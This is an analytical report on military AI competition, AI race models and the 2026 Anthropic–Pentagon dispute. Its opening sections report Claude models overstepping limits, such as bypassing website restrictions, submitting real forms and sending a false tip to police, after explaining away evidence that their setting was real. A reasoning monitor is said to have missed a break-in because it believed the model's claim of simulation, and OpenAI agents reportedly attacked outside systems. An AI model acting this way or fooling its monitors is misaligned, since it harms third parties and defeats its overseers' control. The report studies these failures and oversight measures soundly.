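In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By the September report, it thought the models had shown two kinds of misalignment, explaining away evidence that the systems were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. The company admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

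According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and halted some higher-risk training for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August under new conditions. Testers now have to check that the test environment is sealed, tell the model which systems are off limits, and run a monitor that can end the test. Some training remained paused until a person could review it. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) pointed out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping development.

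On October 9 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken more unintended actions, this time on real websites and during internal use as well as tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions, and that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Some of the sites belonged to the US government, and the White House responded by directing AI companies to secure their systems, according to *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026). The Philadelphia police, who had received a false tip from Claude in July, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

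Anthropic published more than the armed forces did, and sooner. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and the Navy took a year to release its findings on the *Gettysburg*. Anthropic also revised its explanation within six weeks. Disclosure was less risky for Anthropic than for a military, whose enemies would read about its weaknesses, though it could still drive away customers.

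Before the incidents, automated checks had flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, much as Army officials had played down errors in Patriot tests. Anthropic also found that a new kind of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the most serious break-in, because it relied on the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. The second look that Patriot's commanders wanted had a similar weakness, since the people taking it relied on the same false track as the computer.

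Anthropic simulated the most serious incident to check whether newer models had improved. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the incident, took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time in the simulation. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Anthropic is therefore unsure how they would behave in a real one.

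Anthropic decided for itself what to suspend and when to resume. It agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, with access to its records and employees for an initial eight weeks. But the agreement, as Anthropic describes it, does not give METR the power to keep a test suspended. The Air Force had that power over Patriot, which is probably one reason its restriction was still in place 14 years later.

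## Whether military competition pushes unreliable autonomy into use

Officials who want to shorten a weapon's tests often argue that a rival won't wait. Their argument depends on the general claim that competition leads each rival to field a system earlier, and so in a less reliable state, than it would without a competitor. If the claim is true, stricter testing rules won't help much by themselves, because each side will keep finding reasons to waive them.

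It is hard to prove that competition pushes militaries to field unreliable autonomous weapons, because they also field unreliable weapons to save soldiers' lives, to spend a budget before it expires, or because a general's career depends on the program. A rushed weapon is evidence that competition played a role only if the military would have fielded it later without a rival.

### Field it now or test for another year

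Suppose a general can field an autonomous weapon now, with a 10 percent chance of a serious failure that would cost *L*. Another year of testing would cut that chance to 2 percent. It would also bring a 30 percent chance that a rival fields a similar weapon first, which would cost *R*. Fielding now has the lower expected cost if

0.10*L* < 0.02*L* + 0.30*R*

which simplifies to *L* < 3.75*R*. If a failure would cost five times as much as losing the lead, the general should wait. If it would cost only three times as much, the general should field the weapon now. With no rival, *R* is zero and waiting is always cheaper, at least if nobody needs the weapon in the meantime.

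So far the general has counted all the harm from a failure. If civilians, allies or taxpayers would bear three quarters of that harm, and the general counts only the rest, the limit rises to 15*R*. The general would then field the weapon even if a failure would do ten times as much harm as losing the lead.

The rival's generals can do the same calculation. If they decide to hurry, the chance that they move first might rise from 30 percent to 60 percent, which would double the first general's limit and give that general another reason to hurry. Both sides can end up with no lead and with weapons that neither would have fielded without a rival.

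These numbers are invented, and a real general would have trouble finding accurate ones. Testers can at least roughly estimate the 10 percent, but the 30 percent depends on a secret foreign program, and *R* depends on how a future war would go. Someone who wants to field the weapon can exaggerate the rival's progress, and it may be years before anyone can check.

### What race models add

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a more general version for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A disaster is worth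 0 to every team.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team has to set its own just below *s* − Δ to overtake, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity. The second team therefore gains by overtaking only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose and stay ahead. When enmity is 1, the leader's chance of causing a disaster is 80 percent if it is 0.2 ahead and 20 percent if it is 0.8 ahead.

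The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster, depending on what the teams know:

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. Once teams know their own strength, learning about the others can make the race either safer or more dangerous. It makes the race safer in the last row, where enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters more than skill.

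A larger lead doesn't always make a race safer if the trailing state can act first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time and must decide when to use it. If the states are only moderately hostile, or one is far behind, the trailing state holds off unless it catches up, so a gap between them is safer than a close race. If they are very hostile and the trailing state is fairly capable, it gambles on using the technology while still behind, and the danger falls when it catches up.

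Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can partly or wholly cancel its own benefit, because making the riskiest version of a technology somewhat safer may persuade states that were avoiding it to use it.

The models show that the claim is coherent, but they assume that a competitor gains by giving up safety. GAO's view that testing mostly exposes existing defects suggests that a competitor sometimes gains little by skipping tests.

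### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people played a simple race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and paid more. Each Unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

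Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60 percent, and people who were more willing to gamble in a separate task did not choose Unsafe more often. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had just done so. This result held in several versions of the analysis.

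The effect in the paper's title, that being behind makes Unsafe choices more likely, is weaker. It barely reached statistical significance in one of the two fullest analyses and did not reach it in the other. Nobody played alone, so the experiment can't show whether having a rival made people less careful. It does suggest that people copy a rival's recklessness, which would be enough to keep a race going once it had started.

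### Drones that lose their pilots

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, argued in *Technology Roulette* (2018) that militaries pursuing technological superiority would lose control of some of what they built. Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the Pentagon's autonomy directive, warned that if one side's machines decide faster than people can, the other side may feel it has to hand over its own decisions before it is ready. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the worry to much more powerful AI, suggesting that officials who fear falling behind could come to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control.

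The war in Ukraine shows some of this pressure. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a small drone and its pilot just before the drone reaches its target. Both armies have responded by adding software that keeps the drone flying toward a target the pilot has picked, and sometimes software that looks for targets itself.

If jamming stopped four out of five piloted drones, a drone whose software homed in on the wrong object a third of the time would still hit its target more than three times as often as a piloted one. Jamming alone would give crews good reason to use that software, even if the enemy had nothing like it.

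Both armies have also used drones that a human pilot controls through a long fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The pressure of combat therefore favors whichever weapon reaches its target, which isn't always the more autonomous one.

War also shortens the time between writing software and relying on it. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes how developers of Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines drone, satellite and other sensor data, sent updates to units in combat within days. Kreps also reports that India's military deployed its Akashteer air defense network in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures for using it. She worries that such speed leaves little time to practice for jamming and false signals.

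### Reasons to doubt that there is a race

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not fit the usual definition of an arms race, in which rivals push each other into unusually rapid increases in arms or military spending. But he warned that competition could lead militaries to skimp on testing. His critique doesn't refute the claim that competition pushes unreliable systems into use early, because a country can rush a small program through its tests without spending much on it.

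Slow adoption is stronger evidence against the idea that military competition pushes unreliable autonomy into use. According to Kreps, laser-guided bombs and early networks for managing naval battles worked long before they were widely used during the Cold War. Long tests, quarrels between the services and slow changes in doctrine delayed their adoption. The United States had a formidable rival throughout, so rivalry alone doesn't make a military adopt technology quickly. Kreps thinks AI is being adopted faster. Project Maven, a Pentagon program to identify objects in drone video, went from training its algorithms to live operations in less than a year.

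Commanders also distrust weapons that have failed, as Ukrainian crews did with Excalibur and the US Air Force did with Patriot. But distrust seems to delay the use of unproven automation only until an attack makes waiting look worse than using it, as happened when Patriot crews first faced Iraqi missiles.

### Who pays for a mistake

Commanders may be less cautious when other people suffer the consequences of failure. Sullivan (2026) argues in the Lawfare article *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that militaries lack many of the checks that slow companies down. A business that rushes out a bad AI tool can lose customers or face a lawsuit. When a military does so, taxpayers lose the money, civilians may lose their lives, and secrecy makes the error hard to discover. Sullivan teaches law at West Point but writes in a personal capacity.

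One of his examples is Test in Ukraine, a program that lets foreign companies try their weapons at the front. The head of Brave1, the government-backed organization that runs it, promised that companies would have "no need to wait months for testing permits." The companies get quick feedback, while Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the consequences of any failures. Ukraine has reason to accept this because it needs weapons now, but the companies could not have run the same trials at home.

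Another example is Israel's use of AI to suggest targets in Gaza. According to Sullivan, the number of targets rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. Outsiders cannot tell how many mistakes the software makes. But even if it makes none and every target is lawful, more targets can mean many more civilian deaths, because the law of war requires militaries to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage for each strike separately.

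Sullivan's argument fits some failures better than others. When Patriot killed British and American aircrew, the military lost its own people and its allies', and it restricted the weapon within days. When a Predator killed three men near Zhawar Kili who may have been villagers, American officials defended the strike. In the general's calculation, a military bears nearly all the consequences of a shell that misses or a missile that hits a friend, but far fewer of the consequences of misidentifying a civilian. It should therefore work harder to prevent misses and friendly fire.

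AI companies don't bear the full cost of the harm they cause either. A lawsuit can't make a company pay more than it is worth, so other people would bear most of the losses from the largest disasters.

### Telling rivalry from ordinary motives

Officials' statements are weak evidence that rivalry caused a decision. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy describes AI adoption as a race, but an official who wanted a bigger budget or less interference from testers would also have reason to mention China.

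Cases in which the rival drops out are more informative. Fear of a German atomic bomb helped start the American project during the Second World War. Rivalry may have set the project's early pace, but work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested the bomb in July and used it in August against Japan, which was not close to having one. By then the project had other purposes, particularly ending the war with Japan.

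The United States rushed several weapons into use without a rival program to compete with. The insurgents in Iraq weren't building mine-resistant trucks, and the Taliban had no drone to match the Predator. The Pentagon hurried because a weapon could save its troops or do something that nothing else could. That pressure came from an enemy, so an agreement with a competitor to slow down would not have relieved it.

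Sometimes an enemy even makes an army more careful about the tools it uses. Ukrainian soldiers began coordinating on WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient, even though Telegram was unvetted. Kreps writes that in September 2024 their government banned Telegram on official devices because Russia could exploit it.

The best evidence that military competition pushes unreliable autonomy into use would be a program whose officials cut tests after learning that a rival was close and restored them after learning that it wasn't. Comparing similar programs with and without a foreign competitor would also help. Most records of such programs are secret, and most of the public ones are American. The public records give good reason to believe that combat pushes unreliable systems into use, but much less reason to believe that peacetime rivalry alone does.

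### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

AI companies have written competitive pressure into their safety policies. Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for managing severe risks, has allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar clause in a footnote.

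The reasoning behind a clause about rivals is that if a criminal can already get dangerous help from one model, withholding another achieves little. This makes more sense for misuse that the models make equally easy than for misalignment, where each model can add its own risk. Suppose each of two models has a 10 percent chance of escaping its developer's control. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 19 percent, so releasing the second model nearly doubles the risk.

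Under such clauses, each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, usually without seeing all of them. If one company lowers its safeguards, the other may then have grounds to lower its own, and the cycle can repeat. The duty to announce an adjustment would at least let outsiders see this happening.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Under the original idea, from 2023, a company would declare models above a certain level of ability too dangerous to train or release without particular safeguards, and would have to stop if it hadn't built those safeguards in time. The new policy relies more on published risk reports, due every three to six months, which don't block a release whatever their findings.

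Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. This is the general's argument for fielding now, except that *R* is the harm a careless winner might do to the world. But a company that pauses also loses sales, and since both losses are reasons not to pause, outsiders can't tell how much each one influenced the decision. The change does show that a promise to stop is fragile when the company that made it can withdraw it.

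### Proposals to slow down together

Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He thought even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

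*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. As the claim about competition predicts, each company says it would accept a limit that bound everyone, but none stops on its own.

Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that when leading AI companies asked for the race to slow, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, told them to go ahead. He said that they were the frontier and should stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. Saunders also reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, citing China, and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe. Sacks had a point, since the companies asking for a slowdown were the ones that could slow the race. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead, and Amodei noted that some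 kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult without the government's help.

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page agreement to four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding," but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

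In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked instead for a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how quickly AI can improve itself. One of its limits is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one. That wait was among the proposals that companies made in what *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) called a plea for strict limits. Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry writes the rules to suit itself.

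Some people who want strong regulation share that suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that Amodei's September proposals all favored Anthropic, which already did much of what they would require and was ahead in the race. Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors can work inside banks because the law puts them there, but argued that an evaluator working in Anthropic's office for a fifth of its employees' pay would eventually apply for a job there. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wanted regulation, but not a version designed by Anthropic and OpenAI.

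The charge of self-interest is more convincing for some parts of the plan than others. Audits cost a large company little and may keep small ones out. A compulsory wait before using a new model for research would burden the leading companies most, although it might also help the front-runner keep its lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the opposite criticism, that Anthropic is moving too fast. Amodei says that Anthropic leads a "race to the top," in which its safety practices attract good employees and rivals copy those practices. He also admits that being in front speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because the practices are still far from adequate and Anthropic could set a good example from second place.

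In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tried to estimate the effect of a common limit on the computing power used to make models more capable. In the main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit would extend this to 69 months and reduce the chance to about 4 percent. If all three devoted a quarter of their computing power to safety but kept racing, the chance would still be 54 percent. If only one company holds back, its rivals slow down only partly, so the benefit is much smaller.

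These figures illustrate an argument and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, then sets the value of winning just high enough to explain that choice. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be to make companies hurry, but not whether rivalry is the reason real companies hurry.

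A limit on American companies would not end the race with Chinese ones either. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to keep American restrictions on exports to China while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If they are right, the lead leaves room to slow down, as it does for the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but only while it lasts.

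## Frontier models in the US military since 2025

In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a written policy on frontier models based on the argument that a rival won't wait. Within two months, American forces were using one of those models in a war while the Pentagon was trying to expel the company that made it.

The model was Anthropic's Claude, which American defense and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In March 2025 they began using a special version, Claude Gov, and that July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Much of what the public knows about the relationship comes from the lawsuits Anthropic filed after the government ended it, especially the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

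### The January 2026 strategy

On January 9, Defense Secretary Hegseth sent senior officials a six-page AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). He described military AI as a race and wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He didn't estimate either risk or define "alignment." AI researchers use the word for how well a model's aims match what people intend, but officials also use it for agreement among offices. In either sense, he was telling officials to accept imperfect alignment rather than wait.

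He also wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Programs on the operational test office's list normally need a test plan 60 days ahead, so testers could meet both rules only by writing the plan before the model was released.

The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute. It can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires by law for major weapons. But the Pentagon wrote its own manual on testing AI and its own directive on autonomous weapons, so the board could apparently waive parts of both. Whether it has done so isn't public.

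Seven projects were meant to set the pace. One is GenAI.mil, a portal meant to give three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial models. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles, including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Project leaders report every month on how fast they deploy, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects missions. Hegseth asked for no comparable count of errors, so heavy use could count in a system's favor even if people trusted it too much.

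### What Anthropic refused

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic's terms for military users already permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. The company agreed to drop its remaining limits except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

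In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) explained Anthropic's objections to fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. He wrote that the weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and the Pentagon had not accepted. The objection to surveillance was mostly about law and values. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

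The Pentagon could have tested the reliability claim. Amodei had told officials by email that the limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, but his statement included no failure rates.

The Pentagon argued that officials, unlike companies, answer to the public for military decisions, and that commanders can't plan around a supplier that might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company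 had no objection to that use.

Michael's worry is still reasonable, since nobody would want to have to call a software company during a battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) also argues that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. Thayer was writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Pentagon's position.

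Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare resembles an operating envelope, but only a contract enforced it. The company couldn't see what the military asked Claude or stop Claude from answering. It also wanted a prohibition, whereas older manufacturers usually gave warnings. An aircraft maker tells an air force how fast the plane can safely fly, and the air force decides whether to exceed that speed in an emergency. A written warning that Claude was unfit to choose targets by itself might have given the Pentagon the same information without the quarrel over authority. But it would have left the military free to use Claude this way, which Anthropic thought would endanger troops and civilians.

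When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for foreign adversaries, or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

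Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with the company.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The American military planned its strikes using the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. The system grew out of Project Maven, the drone-video program.

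CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and senior officials said they had relied on Maven to identify the most important ones and help choose weapons. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said that people made the final decisions.

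Claude's role is less clear. Early accounts relied on two unnamed sources, and the Pentagon had not explained how it was using the model, according to George Washington University's *Anthropic's Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026). Michael later removed most of the doubt that Maven had depended on Claude when he told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models months earlier (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

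The Decoder summarizes reports by The Washington Post and The Guardian that Maven suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates, ranked them, recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess whether a strike was legal. These reports describe Maven as a whole and don't show which of these tasks Claude did and which Palantir's software did.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The New York Times, citing American officials, reported that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The public evidence doesn't show that AI caused the strike. Maven may have suggested the school, an analyst may have chosen it from an old record, or the weapon may have missed a different target. People have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy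 in Belgrade after planners used outdated maps and databases to locate a different building.

One known disaster isn't enough to estimate an error rate either. If one target in 1,000 was wrong, American forces struck about 13 wrong targets in those 38 days. Some of those strikes might have hit empty buildings and gone unreported.

Critics also point to the pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. If one person needed an hour to check each target, about 42 people would have to be checking at any moment. The American military can easily find that many, and planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. But experts on a particular city, or lawyers who can judge a difficult case, are scarcer. Defense One (2026) warned that the push for faster AI threatened to overwhelm planners' ability to validate data. The speed of the campaign makes this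 plausible, but nobody has publicly traced a particular bad strike to this problem.

### Two courts and two definitions of risk

Hegseth made the supply-chain label official in early March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

One law covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The government had given its reasons in a four-page memo, in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. But nobody disputed that a deployed copy of Claude does not change and that Anthropic cannot access it. Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael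 had written to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

The government told Lin that it could no longer trust Anthropic, but conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The other law, from 2018, defines the risk more broadly. On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the majority's view that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motive didn't matter. They reasoned that although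 Anthropic might be unable to change a deployed model, the Pentagon can't use models that stay "trapped in amber", and Anthropic trains every new one.

This reasoning depends on the Pentagon wanting the newest model. If a model never changes, its maker has no further chance to manipulate it, and testers can keep learning about it. With the 30-day rule, the Pentagon gives up both advantages to get better performance.

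At a hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas said it was still unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions fit every frontier model, so they are good reasons to limit what the military does with such models but poor reasons to replace Claude with ChatGPT.

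The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the 2018 law covered deceptive sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The ruling could also discourage suppliers from admitting weaknesses, if they fear losing military business for calling a product unfit for some use. Crews may then get even fewer warnings than they do now. Testers knew that Patriot misclassified aircraft, for example, but its crews' training never included the warnings.

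On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026) reported in the news site DefenseScoop that month that seventeen former officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive branch. The label under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts.

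### Replacing Claude

By September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified work off Claude, according to Michael, who expected to finish the move that month. For unclassified work, GenAI.mil added xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT alongside Google's Gemini on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

Michael said that depending on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model changes from month to month. Having several suppliers protects the military if one quits or falls behind. It offers less protection against wrong answers, because models from different companies make some of the same mistakes. It also creates more work for testers. If three suppliers each release a new model every three months, testers have a new model to test every month on average.

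Michael also said that troops using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. This doesn't show which model makes the fewest mistakes, because an analyst may well prefer a model that answers quickly and confidently.

Maven is becoming harder to replace. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. One system is easier to maintain and learn than ten. But an analyst who doubts what Maven shows may now have fewer independent systems to check it against, and a fault in Maven can affect more of the military at once.

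In November the Pentagon wouldn't confirm who was running Maven. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office in charge of Maven had been renamed the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". The office's redesigned website named only its two top officials. The January strategy had required "single accountable leaders" for its seven projects, and that standard would suit Maven too.

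GenAI.mil is more modest. One official told Vincent that staff had to run every product through AI before bringing it to the official's office. Another complained that the portal couldn't connect to an inbox or build agents, so work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The restrictions are frustrating, but they also act as an operating envelope, because a model without access to an official's inbox can't send a false order from it.

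### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. It orders agencies to adopt the most advanced models "without delay" and also to assure that every AI system they adopt has four qualities:

- *Reliability* means performing as required, without failure, under given conditions.
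- *Robustness* means keeping up performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions.
- *Steerability* means that people can shape the system's internal behavior toward chosen objectives.
- *Controllability* means that people can monitor the system and correct it.

Robustness in this sense is the opposite of brittleness. No available test can show that a frontier model is robust in every circumstance, so much depends on what evidence officials accept as sufficient. The memorandum requires systems to be "designed to be" robust, which is easier to establish than whether they are robust. It also requires rigorous testing, but it does not set a maximum failure rate or name an official who must reject a model that performs poorly.

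In response to the Anthropic dispute, agencies must also ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. This prevents one kind of sabotage, but it also means a company that discovers a dangerous fault can't correct it until officials agree.

Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Exceptions last a year at most, and the agency's head must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets no expiry date for waivers of its senior reviews, so an agency has to justify keeping such a company more often than the Pentagon has to justify skipping a weapon's review.

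Readers disagreed about how cautious the memorandum is. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described it as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that it paid only lip service to civil liberties. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) described the memorandum and an executive order on AI security as more cautious than the administration's earlier approach. The text supports both views because it requires speed and assurance without explaining what to do when they conflict.

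How agencies resolve that conflict will depend on the detailed rules, which were due in September and October.

| Due in 2026 | Task | What is public as of early December |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | No new version |
| September 3 | Issue a policy for AI in national security systems | No confirmation |
| September 3 | Issue a classified annex | No confirmation |
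| September 3 | Plan for more computing power and an AI test range | No confirmation |
| October 3 | Speed up buying from several suppliers | More models on GenAI.mil, but no confirmation of new buying procedures |
| October 3 | Write a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance | No confirmation |
| October 3 | Submit standard methods for testing AI | No confirmation |
| October 3 | Train staff in what AI can and can't do | No confirmation |

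Outsiders can't currently confirm that agencies met any of these eight deadlines. Agencies may have met some in secret, since the annex is classified and White House officials review the test methods before any publication.

### What a test of a military model could show

The standard test methods will have to work on models that have no complete specification and may recognize when they are being tested. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI models, recommended that national security agencies test for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its users don't share. It also recommended control tests, which assume that a model is working against its users and measure whether the surrounding safeguards would stop it.

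In their August 2026 paper on agents in military command and control, Richard and colleagues worry more about which claims test results can support, and they favor narrower claims about an agent on a bounded mission.

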